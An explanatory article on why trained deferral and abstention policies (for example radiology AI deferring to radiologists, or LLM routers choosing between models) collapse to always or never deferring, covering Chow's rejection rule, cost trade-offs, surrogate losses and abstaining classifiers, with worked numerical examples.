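# Why learned deferral policies collapse to always deferring or never deferring

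## What is a learned deferral policy, and when has it collapsed?

A learned deferral policy is a rule, trained from data, that determines whether a machine learning system answers a case itself or passes it on. The case may go to a person, to a stronger and more expensive model, or to no one, as when a chatbot replies "I don't know". Researchers have worked on such rules since at least 1970, and their uses now include medical scans, content moderation and services that spread questions over several language models. The system should keep the cases it handles well and pass on those that a person or another model would handle better. Training sometimes produces a policy that passes on every case or none.

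*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes an example from the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Using 41,469 past exams, a Dutch team tested an AI model that estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the model's decision was final. The two radiologists read the rest. The model decided 38% of the exams, and the results were close to those of ordinary double reading, with 6.6 cancers found per thousand exams instead of 6.7, and 23.6 women called back per thousand instead of 23.9.

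Now suppose someone tightens the limit on uncertainty until no scan qualifies. The radiologists then read every scan, as they would without the model. If the limit is loose enough, the model reads every scan alone, including the ones it reads badly. In both cases the policy has become constant, meaning it makes the same decision whichever scan comes in.

The accuracy lost by using a constant policy can be measured. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) compared a model alone, a single radiologist alone, and a selective policy on the same German scans, taken at two sites that had supplied no training data. The model alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. The radiologist alone caught 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the model decided only the scans it was confident about and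 the radiologist took the rest, they caught 89.8% and cleared 94.3%. The study was a simulation on old records that assumed radiologists would accept every confident verdict from the model, and it was funded by Vara, which employed several of its authors. It is still the right comparison, because it tests a selective policy against both constant ones.

### The parts, and three ways to set a price

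The *input*, x, is the data the system receives, here the X-ray images. The *label*, y, is the right answer. A *classifier* turns the input into an answer, usually with a *confidence*, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A second component, the *rejector*, decides who handles the case. Engineers call it a *router* when there are several models to choose from. The *expert* is whoever receives a deferred case. An expert may have information the system lacks, such as the patient's history, and still be wrong more often than the system. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers itself, and the *deferral rate* is the share it passes to the expert. In the Dutch study, coverage was 38% and the deferral rate was 62%.

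Deferring has to carry a penalty, or there would be little reason for a system with a decent expert behind it to answer at all. Researchers penalize deferral in three ways, and much of the confusion about collapse comes from mixing them up.

In *classification with a reject option*, the system can abstain without passing the case to a particular expert. The designer assigns a fixed loss to each abstention, such as a fifth of the loss from a wrong answer. The best policy abstains whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds this fixed loss.

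*Selective prediction* sets a target instead of a penalty for abstaining. The designer may fix the coverage and minimize errors among the answered cases, or fix a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy in both versions, as with the reject option, is to answer inputs whose expected error is below some cut-off, abstain on those above it, and if necessary choose at random for those exactly on it. The three differ only in how the cut-off is determined, but that difference matters for collapse. Requiring at least 70% coverage rules out total abstention, whereas a constant penalty rules out no policy, and a badly chosen one can make total abstention optimal.

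Error among answered cases can also mislead on its own, because a system can nearly always reduce it by answering less. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe this trade-off in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and call both extremes, answering nearly everything with low accuracy and answering rarely with high accuracy, "inadequate for practical use". That is a sensible warning to engineers, but it can't serve as a definition of failure, because sometimes an extreme is the best policy available.

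The third setting is *learning to defer*, in which a specific expert decides the deferred cases and the penalty for deferring depends on how often that expert is wrong about similar cases. Most work on handing decisions to humans uses this setting, as does most work on routing between language models.

### What one case costs

Write r = 0 when the system answers and r = 1 when it defers. Let s be 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let e be the same for the expert's answer. The *fee*, c, is the charge for consulting the expert at all, whether or not the expert turns out to be right. One case then costs

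cost = (1 − r) · s + r · (e + c)

and the policy's score is the average of this over all cases, lower being better. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, use this form with a general loss in place of the zeros and ones. The *price of deferral* is the whole second bracket in expectation: the fee plus the expert's expected error. Delete e and the formula falls back to the reject option.

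Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, were largely responsible for replacing the constant penalty for deferring with the decision-maker's own loss on each example. They objected that a system that rejects whenever it is unsure does not account for who takes over the case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Under a constant penalty, it passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the unsure model.

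They also proved that the change makes no difference when the decision-maker loses the same amount, α, on every example. Learning to defer with a penalty of c is then the same problem as rejection with a constant penalty of α + c. The simplest case is an infallible expert, for whom α = 0. The equivalence also holds, on average, for an expert whose chance of error is the same on every input. If a radiologist misreads one scan in ten of every type and each consultation adds a penalty of 0.05, the expected loss per referral is 0.15, and there is no variation in the radiologist's accuracy for the rejector to learn. Once the expert is better on some inputs than on others, a constant penalty misstates the expected loss of nearly every referral.

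Madras and colleagues tested this on criminal-justice and health records, with separately trained networks standing in for the human decision-makers. In one test they flipped the stand-in's answers for one subgroup with 30% probability, which made it less accurate overall than the model. On the criminal-justice data, the best deferring models still outperformed both the stand-in and an ordinary classifier working alone, because they deferred more of the cases on which the stand-in was still reliable. Deferring can therefore be better than never deferring even when the expert is less accurate on average than the model. However, simulated experts make more regular errors than real ones, and a real radiologist's errors may not be predictable from the model's inputs.

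Later work extends the formula but keeps its form. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives each of several experts a separate fee, which may vary with the input. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the expert's chance of being right changes over time. The expected loss from deferring the same scan can therefore rise or fall even when the fee is fixed, and a policy that was right may become wrong.

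### Why training minimises something else

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with the cost above. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves the rejector's 0 or 1 and the classifier's label unchanged, so the cost doesn't change either. The slope is therefore zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in. At a few isolated points, a decision flips and the cost jumps, so the slope does not exist.

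Better search algorithms don't solve the general case either. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied one of the simplest versions of the problem. There are two labels, the classifier and the rejector each draw one straight boundary through the data, and some such pair is guaranteed to make no errors together with the human. They proved that even then, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than random guessing, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Their exact method works only on datasets up to moderate size.

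Practitioners therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the true cost. Madras and colleagues built one by having the rejector output a probability of deferring, π, instead of a yes or no. The loss on a case becomes (1 − π) times the classifier's loss plus π times the expert's. The classifier's loss is now a smooth penalty on its predicted probability, replacing the 0 or 1 in the formula above, so small changes in the parameters change the total loss slightly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) instead treats "defer" as one more label the classifier can choose.

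A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, also minimises the true cost. Real training searches a limited set of functions with finite data, so a consistent surrogate can still produce a bad policy. In the Madras scheme, the trained system defers whenever π exceeds 0.5, so a network that outputs 0.45 on every scan never defers, and one that outputs 0.55 on every scan always does. Mozannar and colleagues also built a small artificial problem that has a perfect pair of classifier and rejector, but none of the earlier methods they tried on it found a good pair.

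### Telling a collapse from a sensible constant

You can't tell from its behavior alone whether a policy that always or never defers is a mistake or the best available. Training has *collapsed* if it ends in (nearly) always or (nearly) never deferring even though a selective policy using the same information would score better than both constant policies. If no selective policy would, a constant policy is *justified*.

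The answer can change with the fee, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of scans are clear and 30% are murky. The model misreads 2% of the clear scans and 30% of the murky ones, while the radiologist misreads 4% and 10%. The table gives the cost per 100 scans, counted in errors, for two fees.

| Policy | Fee of 0.05 | Fee of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Always refer | 10.8 | 30.8 |
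| Refer the murky scans | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Refer 30% of scans at random | 10.5 | 16.5 |

At the lower fee, referring only the murky scans costs little more than half as much as always referring or never referring, so a system that learns either of those constant policies has collapsed. At the higher fee, never referring is correct, because the radiologist removes 20 errors per 100 murky scans (the *gain from deferring*) but charges the equivalent of 25 errors.

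In the bottom row, nothing in the image indicates which scans are murky. The system can then only choose scans to refer at random, which always gives a cost between those of always referring and never referring. Never referring is therefore justified even at the lower fee, although anyone who knew which scans to refer could halve the cost.

Real cases of collapse clearly pass the test. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares training methods on a task with two experts where the best possible policy defers 15% of the time (a coverage of 0.85). One method never deferred, and another deferred 87% of the time. Three others ended close to 15% and close to the lowest achievable cost, so the information needed to defer well was available and the first two methods failed to use it. Something similar can happen to language models penalized for wrong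 answers, which may gradually stop answering at all, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).

Evidence from routers is harder to interpret. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied routers that choose among eleven language models. As the permitted spending per question rose, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An *oracle*, an imaginary router that already knows how each model will do on each question, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20%. This gap alone doesn't show collapse, because the oracle has information no real router has. The better evidence is that Lai and colleagues trained a router that works from the question alone, and it maintained answer quality at lower cost. Even so, sending almost every question to GPT-4 is a failure only if the score includes money. It may be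 reasonable if only answer quality matters and the budget is just a ceiling.

*PaSM* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an oracle can mislead. It compares using a router to pick a blend of two versions of the same language model for each question with using one fixed blend for all questions. No human expert is involved, but the same reasoning applies to deferral. An oracle beat the best fixed blends by 15 points on a scale of 100, but all six kinds of trained router did worse on average than the fixed blend, five of them by more than five points. The routers kept moving questions to weaker blends, and the information they could get from the questions didn't make up for the loss.

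Tian and colleagues switch a router on only if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its gain over the best fixed choice is above zero. They measure the gain on cases kept out of training and resample those cases many times to estimate how much of it could be luck. If the router fails the test, they keep the fixed choice. If a selective deferral policy passes this test against both always deferring and never deferring, that is strong evidence that a constant result was a collapse. If every selective policy tried so far loses, that is weaker evidence that the constant policy is justified, because nobody may have trained the right selective policy yet.

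## At what price is always or never deferring the best policy?

Whether always or never deferring is the best policy depends on how the penalty for deferring compares with the benefit. The simplest case has no expert and a fixed penalty for each abstention. An engineer found the best policy for this case in the 1950s, for machines that read printed numerals.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on recognizing numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character and leave it for rescanning or manual inspection. His 1957 and 1970 papers, both in the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), derive the rejection rule with the lowest expected cost.

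Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs t. For an input x, let m(x) be the probability of the most likely label. A system that answers with that label is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so answering costs 1 − m(x) on average. Abstaining costs t. The system should therefore abstain when

1 − m(x) > t

and answer when the left side is smaller. If the two sides are equal, it doesn't matter. The total cost is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input has no effect on the others, so taking the cheaper action on each input gives the lowest possible total.

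At a price of 0.2, the rule depends only on whether the top label's probability is above or below 0.8, so it doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is over 0.88 or over 0.96, because the system answers either way.

The price t is the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. If a manual inspection costs a bank $10 and a misread check costs it $50, t is 0.2. If the cost of a misread doubles, t falls to 0.1 and the machine should send more checks for inspection. If right answers also have a cost, or a reward (counted as a negative cost), it must be subtracted from both figures before dividing. The same calculation gives the confidence below which a language model should reply "I don't know".

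With K possible labels, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/K, because K probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be smaller than that. Predicting that label is therefore wrong with probability at most 1 − 1/K, so never abstaining is optimal at any price of 1 − 1/K or above. This threshold is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and 0.9 for the ten digits. At a price of 0.6, abstaining is never worthwhile on a yes-or-no task, even for inputs where the classifier can do no better than a coin toss, but it can still be optimal on the digit task.

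This limit holds for any data, but on a particular dataset never abstaining may be the best policy at a far lower price. For example, if a classifier's confidence is accurate and at least 95% on every input, never abstaining is best at any price above 0.05.

At a price of zero, always abstaining is an optimal policy, because answering is never better and is strictly worse wherever the label is at all uncertain. Chow described a system of this kind in 1957 and called it "error-free". It answers only if the signal could have come from only one character. Some signals meet this condition if the noise has a limited range, but if the noise follows a normal distribution, any character could produce any signal, so the system rejects everything.

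Between these extremes, the price t limits how often the system should abstain. Abstaining is right only on inputs where the chance of error is at least t, so the share of such inputs can't exceed the error rate the system would have if it answered everything, divided by t. Hellman and Raviv (1970) proved this for two labels in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, and the argument works for any number. For example, a classifier that would err on 2% of inputs should abstain on at most 10% of them at a price of 0.2, so the price can't explain why it abstains on all of them.

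All this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the system estimates the probabilities badly. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images.

### Adding an expert

With an expert, the price of deferral is no longer a constant t but the fee, c, plus the expert's chance of error on the input, e(x). If s(x) is the system's own chance of error, the system should defer when

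s(x) − e(x) > c

The left side is the gain from deferring. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) state the rule in this general form in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* also applies it to numerical predictions, with squared error in place of the chance of a mistake. If there are several experts, the system compares its own expected error with the lowest sum of fee and expected error among them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* proves that, without fees, the system should keep the case whenever its top label is at least as likely to be right as the best expert for that input.

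In this invented example, half the cases are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard. The model's chance of error is 0.05 on easy cases, 0.25 on medium ones and 0.45 on hard ones. The expert's is 0.10 on all of them. The gains from deferring are therefore −0.05, 0.15 and 0.35. The table gives the average cost per case, where a negative fee is a subsidy for deferring.

| Policy | Fee −0.10 | Fee 0 | Fee 0.10 | Fee 0.20 | Fee 0.40 |
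|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Defer hard cases | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Defer medium and hard cases | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Always defer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At a fee of 0.20, the best policy defers only the hard cases and costs 0.16, compared with 0.19 for never deferring and 0.30 for always deferring. Once the fee passes 0.35, even hard cases aren't worth deferring, so never deferring is best. Always deferring is best only with a subsidy of more than 0.05, because the model is better than the expert on easy cases, even though the expert makes about half as many errors overall.

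The average gain here, 0.09, determines only which of the two constant policies is better. For any fee between 0.09 and 0.35, never deferring beats always deferring, but the hard cases are still worth deferring. A designer who tested only the two constant policies might miss this and decide the expert wasn't worth the fee. Never deferring is the best policy only if the fee is at least as high as the largest gain, and always deferring is best only if the fee is no higher than the smallest gain.

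Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out how well a system has to choose its cases in order to win. They had no fee, but it can simply be added to the expert's error. When never deferring is the better constant policy, a selective policy beats it if

(c − average gain) × deferral rate < covariance of deferring and gain

The covariance is large when the system mostly defers cases with above-average gains. In the example, when the system defers the hard cases at a fee of 0.20, the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.052, and the policy saves the difference, 0.03. The covariance is zero if the system defers without regard to the input or if the gain is the same on every input, and in either case the system can't do better than the better of the two constant policies.

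### How the deferral rate responds to the fee

Under the optimal rule, the deferral rate is the share of cases whose gain exceeds the fee. In the three-group example, the rate falls from 100% to 50% as the fee passes −0.05, then to 20% at 0.15 and to zero at 0.35. Raising the fee from 0.34 to 0.36 therefore ends deferral, even though the much larger increase from 0.16 to 0.34 leaves the rate unchanged.

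In 1970, Chow gave an example in which the rejection rate changes in a single step as the price of rejection rises. Two classes are equally common. On three-eighths of the inputs, one class is twice as likely as the other, so the chance of error is one-third. On the rest, the label is certain. The best system rejects all the uncertain inputs if the price is below one-third and rejects nothing if it is above.

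Gains that vary smoothly can produce nearly the same jump if they lie close together. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The best policy defers more than 99% of cases at a fee of 0.05, which is two and a half standard deviations below the average, and fewer than 1% at a fee of 0.15, which is equally far above it. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation is 0.20, both fees are only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average, and the same increase in the fee lowers the deferral rate from about 60% to 40%. When gains are close together, deferral can therefore nearly disappear after a modest rise in the fee even if training found the optimal policy.

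When the gains from deferring are similar across cases, choosing which cases to defer also helps little. With the smaller spread and a fee of 0.05, perfect selection beats always deferring by the equivalent of only about four errors per 100,000 cases. Even at a fee of 0.10, where the two constant policies tie, perfect selection saves the equivalent of less than one error per hundred cases, compared with eight per hundred under the larger spread.

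Bunched gains do make the policy more sensitive to estimation errors, though. Suppose the fee is 0.15, the spread is 0.02, and a router overestimates every gain by 0.10. It will defer more than 99% of cases when it should defer fewer than 1%, a loss equal to about five extra errors per hundred cases. With the larger spread, the same overestimate raises the deferral rate only from 40% to 60%.

Routers for language models have the same structure. RouteLLM estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one, and uses the strong model if the estimate passes a cutoff. The cutoff plays the same role as the fee, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains, and it determines the share of questions that go to the strong model. RouteLLM's trained routers also work on new pairs of models without retraining, though less well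 when the strong model's advantage is on different questions than in the original pair.

However, the old cutoff may not suit the new pair. Suppose every gain is 0.10 smaller for the new pair and the ranking of questions is unchanged. The router will still send the same share of questions to the strong model, but if the gains are close together, the best share may have dropped from nearly all to almost none.

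### When the signal is weak

A real system can't observe the gain on each case, so it has to predict the gain from some *signal*, such as the wording of a question or the model's confidence. The best prediction is the average gain over all cases with the same signal, and the best policy defers when that average exceeds the fee.

If the signal carries no information about difficulty, as with the scans that showed no sign of being murky, every case in the three-group example has a predicted gain of 0.09. The system should then defer every case when the fee is below 0.09 and none when it is above.

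A somewhat informative signal may not change this. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the hard cases and 30% of the others. Out of every hundred cases, it flags 36, of which 12 are hard. The average gain from deferring is 0.13 for flagged cases and 0.07 for the rest, so the predicted gains differ by only about 0.06, although the true gains range from −0.05 to 0.35. At a fee of 0.20, the system should still never defer, because most flagged cases aren't hard and their average gain is below the fee.

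This narrowing happens with any imperfect signal. The variance of the true gains is the variance of the predicted gains plus the variance that remains among cases with the same signal, so the less the signal explains, the less the predicted gains vary. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the signal explains 1% of their variance. Because standard deviation is the square root of variance, the predicted gains have a standard deviation of one tenth of 0.20, or 0.02. If they are normally distributed, this is the bunched case described above, where raising the fee from 0.05 to 0.15 takes deferral from almost all cases to almost none. With perfect information, the same increase would take deferral from 60% to 40%.

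At a fee of 0.05 in this example, always deferring saves the equivalent of 5 errors per hundred cases compared with never deferring. The best use of the weak signal saves barely more than that, while perfect information would save nearly 11. Always deferring wastes a lot of the expert's time. A better signal could help, but a better loss function or longer training can't, because the weak signal is the only information the system has.

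How good the signal has to be depends on how much the gains vary. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, a doctor and an algorithm grade disease severity in two equally common types of patient. On average the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. The combined system gives a weight of three-quarters to whichever is better for the patient's type, which is like picking the right one three times out of four.

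In one version, the algorithm is off by 0.35 grades on one type and 0.65 on the other, while the doctor is off by 1 and 0.5. The combination is off by 0.53, slightly worse than using the algorithm for everyone. In another version, the average errors and the quality of selection are the same, but the errors differ more between the types. The combination is then off by only 0.45, which is better than using the algorithm for everyone.

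Evidence from language models suggests that weak signals are common. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) distinguishes what an oracle could gain by choosing a model for each question, what the best possible policy could gain from a specified signal, and what a trained router actually gains. Part of the oracle's advantage can be luck. If two models each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, the oracle scores 96%, even though there is no reason to prefer either model on any question. Only the gap between the best possible policy and the trained router can count as a failure of training.

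Shihab and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the strongest prompt-based router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that advantage. After they corrected for picking the best of eleven policies, the confidence interval for the improvement reached zero on every benchmark. Always using the best single model is hard to beat under those conditions, though a richer signal might change that.

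The result in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) is harder to interpret. The paper tested three versions of a router that predicts which of several models a question needs. One used all thirteen features of the question, one used only its length, and one used everything except its length. On 3,000 general questions, all three scored 79.3%, the same as always naming the smallest model, and they almost never named another. The paper calls this "routing collapse". But if a router is trained only to name the right model as often as possible, it should always name the smallest one unless some feature makes another more likely to be the right one. A weak signal would therefore give the same result as failed training. The router's answers were 7.9 points worse than an oracle's, but that gap includes luck, so it doesn't show which of the two is the cause.

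A signal may also predict the system's errors very well and still be useless for deciding when to defer. In the three-group example, suppose the expert's chance of error is instead 0 on easy cases, 0.20 on medium ones and 0.40 on hard ones. A signal that identifies difficulty perfectly would then predict the system's error, which still ranges from 0.05 to 0.45, but the gain from deferring would be 0.05 in every group. The best policy would therefore be to defer everything or nothing, depending on the fee. Donahue and colleagues show that selective deferral can still help when both parties struggle with the same cases, as long as the difference between their errors varies enough.

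Language models seem to have trouble with this distinction. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) studied routers that decide when to use a more compute-intensive method on a reasoning task. Trained routers solved about 61% of the tasks, while a simple reference rule solved 65%. The large language model gpt-oss-120b, acting as the router, solved 73.8%, but it used 71,300 tokens per task, compared with 28,900 for the simple rule. It chose a method that used more compute than necessary in 33.3% of cases and one that used too little in 18%.

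Using the expert's confidence as well as the system's own doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two or more decision-makers answering yes-or-no questions. Each is *calibrated*, meaning that of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability of "yes", 90% are "yes". The paper proves that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate decision-maker, unless the rule essentially always follows the same decision-maker. Even following whoever is most confident can fail in this way.

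But calibration describes each party separately. Suppose a model is 90% sure on each of ten scans and gets nine right. A radiologist who is 80% sure agrees with the model on those nine and correctly disagrees on the tenth. Following the more confident party gives the wrong answer on the only scan where the choice mattered. Doing so is safe only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain. One party could therefore decide everything, with the other correcting only its obvious mistakes.

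This is a guarantee against the worst case, so a selective policy may still do much better than a constant one at a particular hospital. But Peng and colleagues argue that, to find out which cases to defer, a system needs examples that show the model's prediction, the expert's prediction and the right answer together.

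## How does an abstention penalty during training tip a network to one extreme?

A network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time can end up always or never abstaining, even when the abstention penalty is sensible and the input shows which cases are hard. Early in training it can't classify anything, so abstaining is the quickest way to lower the loss, and it then learns little about classifying from the cases on which it abstains.

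### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, proposed the deep abstaining classifier for training data in which some labels are wrong. An ordinary classifier has one output per class. Theirs has an extra output for abstaining, and all the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. If a is the probability on the abstention output, the loss on one training example is

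loss = (1 − a) · h + α · log(1 / (1 − a))

Here h is the *cross-entropy*, the usual training loss for classifiers. It is minus the natural logarithm of the right label's probability, after the probabilities of the real classes are rescaled to add up to 1. It is zero when the network is certain of the right label and grows without limit as that label's rescaled probability approaches zero. A higher value of a shrinks the first term, so abstaining reduces the loss from a bad prediction. The second term penalizes abstaining, with a weight, α, that the designer sets.

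For a given h, the best a is easy to find. Raising a slightly lowers the first term at a rate of h and raises the second at a rate of α/(1 − a). The two rates balance when 1 − a = α/h, so the best abstention probability is

a = 1 − α/h if h is greater than α, and a = 0 otherwise.

An untrained network with ten classes gives each a share of about 0.1, so h is 2.30. If α is 0.5, the loss is lowest when a is 1 − 0.5/2.30, or about 0.78. The abstention output is then by far the largest on every image, so the network abstains on all of them.

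That policy is reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, and the same formula gives a selective policy later in training. Suppose a tenth of the images have random labels, the rest have labels the network can learn perfectly, and the two kinds of image look different. On new images with random labels, h stays at 2.30 or more, so the best a is about 0.78. On the other new images, h falls to nearly zero and the best a is zero. The loss therefore rewards selective abstention, and a constant policy here is a failure of training.

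Training weighs the abstention penalty against cross-entropy, while Chow's rule weighs it against the chance of error. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.6 on each of two images. On the first, a single other label has the remaining 0.4, and on the second, nine labels share it equally. Chow's rule treats the images alike because the chance of error is 0.4 on both. But their expected cross-entropies are 0.67 and 1.55, so with α at 0.7 the best a is zero on the first image and 0.55 on the second.

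### Why abstaining slows learning

The loss multiplies h by 1 − a, which shrinks the part of the gradient that trains the network to distinguish the real classes. The table shows this effect on an untrained ten-class network, with a set to its best value for each penalty weight.

| Penalty weight α | Abstention probability | Gradient for the real classes, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
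| 2.30 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.4% |

At the best a, the remaining share of the gradient is α/h, so the network learns least from the examples it gets most wrong. In ordinary training, it learns most from them. If the right label has a share of 0.01, the gradient raising its raw score (the number the network computes before converting to probabilities) has a size of 0.99, compared with 0.45 if the share is 0.55. With abstention and an α of 0.5, the sizes are 0.11 and 0.38.

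An uncertain network abstains, which slows its learning and keeps it uncertain. This feedback loop also runs the other way, because a network that improves abstains less and then improves faster. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar trap for language models.

The abstention output can also be slow to leave either extreme, because the gradient of its raw score is a · [α − (1 − a) · h]. This gradient is tiny when a is close to zero, so a network that hardly ever abstains is slow to start. When a is close to 1, the gradient is about α, so a network that nearly always abstains is slow to stop if the penalty weight is small.

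Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that gradient descent never lowers the raw score of the right label on any example, however much the network abstains. This might seem to rule out collapse. Let p be the probability of the right label, q the total probability of the wrong ones, and a the probability of abstaining. One part of the gradient raises the score and has size q. The only part that can lower it has size a · p · log(1 + q/p). Since log(1 + x) is never more than x, this second part is at most a · q, which can't exceed q.

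The lemma guarantees an upward push of at least (1 − a) · q, but that bound vanishes as a approaches 1, so the lemma guarantees the direction of change but not its speed. The penalty adds a further push, but it raises the scores of all the real classes, so it mainly reduces abstention and doesn't help the network distinguish a cat from a dog.

According to a second lemma in the same paper, if α stays fixed and training continues indefinitely, the abstention rate tends to either 0 or 1. The proof is only a sketch. If α is close to zero, the network soon abstains on everything and the gradients disappear. Otherwise, the training label's score keeps rising on every example until h falls below α, and the best a is then zero. This happens even if the labels are random, because large networks can memorize them.

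The sketch therefore depends on the network being able to memorize its training set. With unlimited fresh data, it could not memorize, and the selective minimum would remain. But real training sets are finite, and in experiments with several fixed values of α, networks did tend to end up abstaining on every input or on none.

### Warm-up and the smudged images

In Thulasidasan and colleagues' remedy, the network first trains for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without abstaining. During this *warm-up*, the training program keeps a running average of (1 − a) · h. Afterward, α starts at 1/64 of that average and rises by the same amount each epoch until it reaches a final value.

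Such a low starting value makes the network abstain on all but the easiest examples. If the average were 0.64, α would start at 0.01, and the best value of a would be above one half wherever the right label's share was below about 98%. This need not cause collapse, because the network has learned useful features by then and the rising penalty steadily reduces the benefit of abstaining.

A test of the method used photographs from ten classes, with 5,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. A smudge was added to 10% of the training images, and those images were given random labels. After the warm-up, the network abstained on nearly every image, then on fewer and fewer, until the rate settled at about 10% between epochs 120 and 150. On test images, it abstained on almost exactly the smudged ones, although nothing in the training data identified the smudge as a sign of a random label.

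This lasted until epoch 160, when the training schedule cut the size of the parameter updates and the network began to memorize the random labels and stopped abstaining on them. In the runs with a fixed α, abstention also dropped steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when the schedule made similar cuts. The rising penalty prevents total abstention, but the network can still stop abstaining later in training. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest tracking the loss on the real classes in validation data to decide when to stop training.

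The experiment is good evidence that the timing of abstention matters, but weaker evidence that early abstention traps a network permanently. According to the paper, a network trained with abstention from the start reaches the same balance of abstention and accuracy but takes more epochs. The feedback only caused a delay in this case, though it was more persistent with a different loss.

### Deep Gamblers and the price of betting

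*Deep Gamblers* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats classification as betting on a horse race. The network splits a stake of 1 between bets on K classes and a reserve, a. If it bets b on the right class, it ends with o · b + a, where o is the payoff. Training maximizes the average logarithm of this amount, and the reserve serves as the abstention score.

If the payoff is 1 or less, the network does best by keeping its whole stake. Betting leaves it with at most b + a, which can't exceed 1, whereas keeping everything gives exactly 1 whichever class is right. Betting can match that only if the payoff is exactly 1 and the network puts its entire bet on a label that is certain to be right.

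If the payoff o is above the number of classes K, the best strategy is to keep nothing in reserve. Dividing a reserve of size a equally among the classes adds o · a/K to the winnings whichever class is right, which is more than the a given up. When o equals K, keeping the reserve and dividing it equally return the same amount.

Between these limits, the best reserve depends on the input. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that the network should keep the whole stake if the top class's probability is below 1/o. With a payoff of o = 2, a network that is 60% sure should bet 0.2 and keep 0.8, and one that is 90% sure should bet 0.8. The 1/o threshold is the same as the cut-off in Chow's rule for an abstention penalty of 1 − 1/o. The two limits on the payoff therefore match the limits on the penalty under that rule, zero and 1 − 1/K.

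Training can collapse to always abstaining even when the payoff is within the limits. An untrained network can't yet tell ten classes apart, so it can do no better than give each a probability of 0.1. At any payoff below 10, its loss is then lowest if it keeps the whole stake in reserve. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* calls this "trivial learning". The reserve is returned whichever class is right, so the network can lower its loss by raising the reserve, without learning anything about the images. Once the reserve reaches 1, the gradient vanishes.

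Ziyin and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With payoffs below 6.3, their networks learned only to abstain. At 6.3 and above, they performed at least as well as networks trained in the ordinary way. When they first trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs, the lower payoffs worked too, and the best model used a payoff of 2.2. Its error rate was 0.66% at 80% coverage. Since the same loss led to a good selective policy after this initial training, total abstention at low payoffs was a collapse and not the correct response to the payoff.
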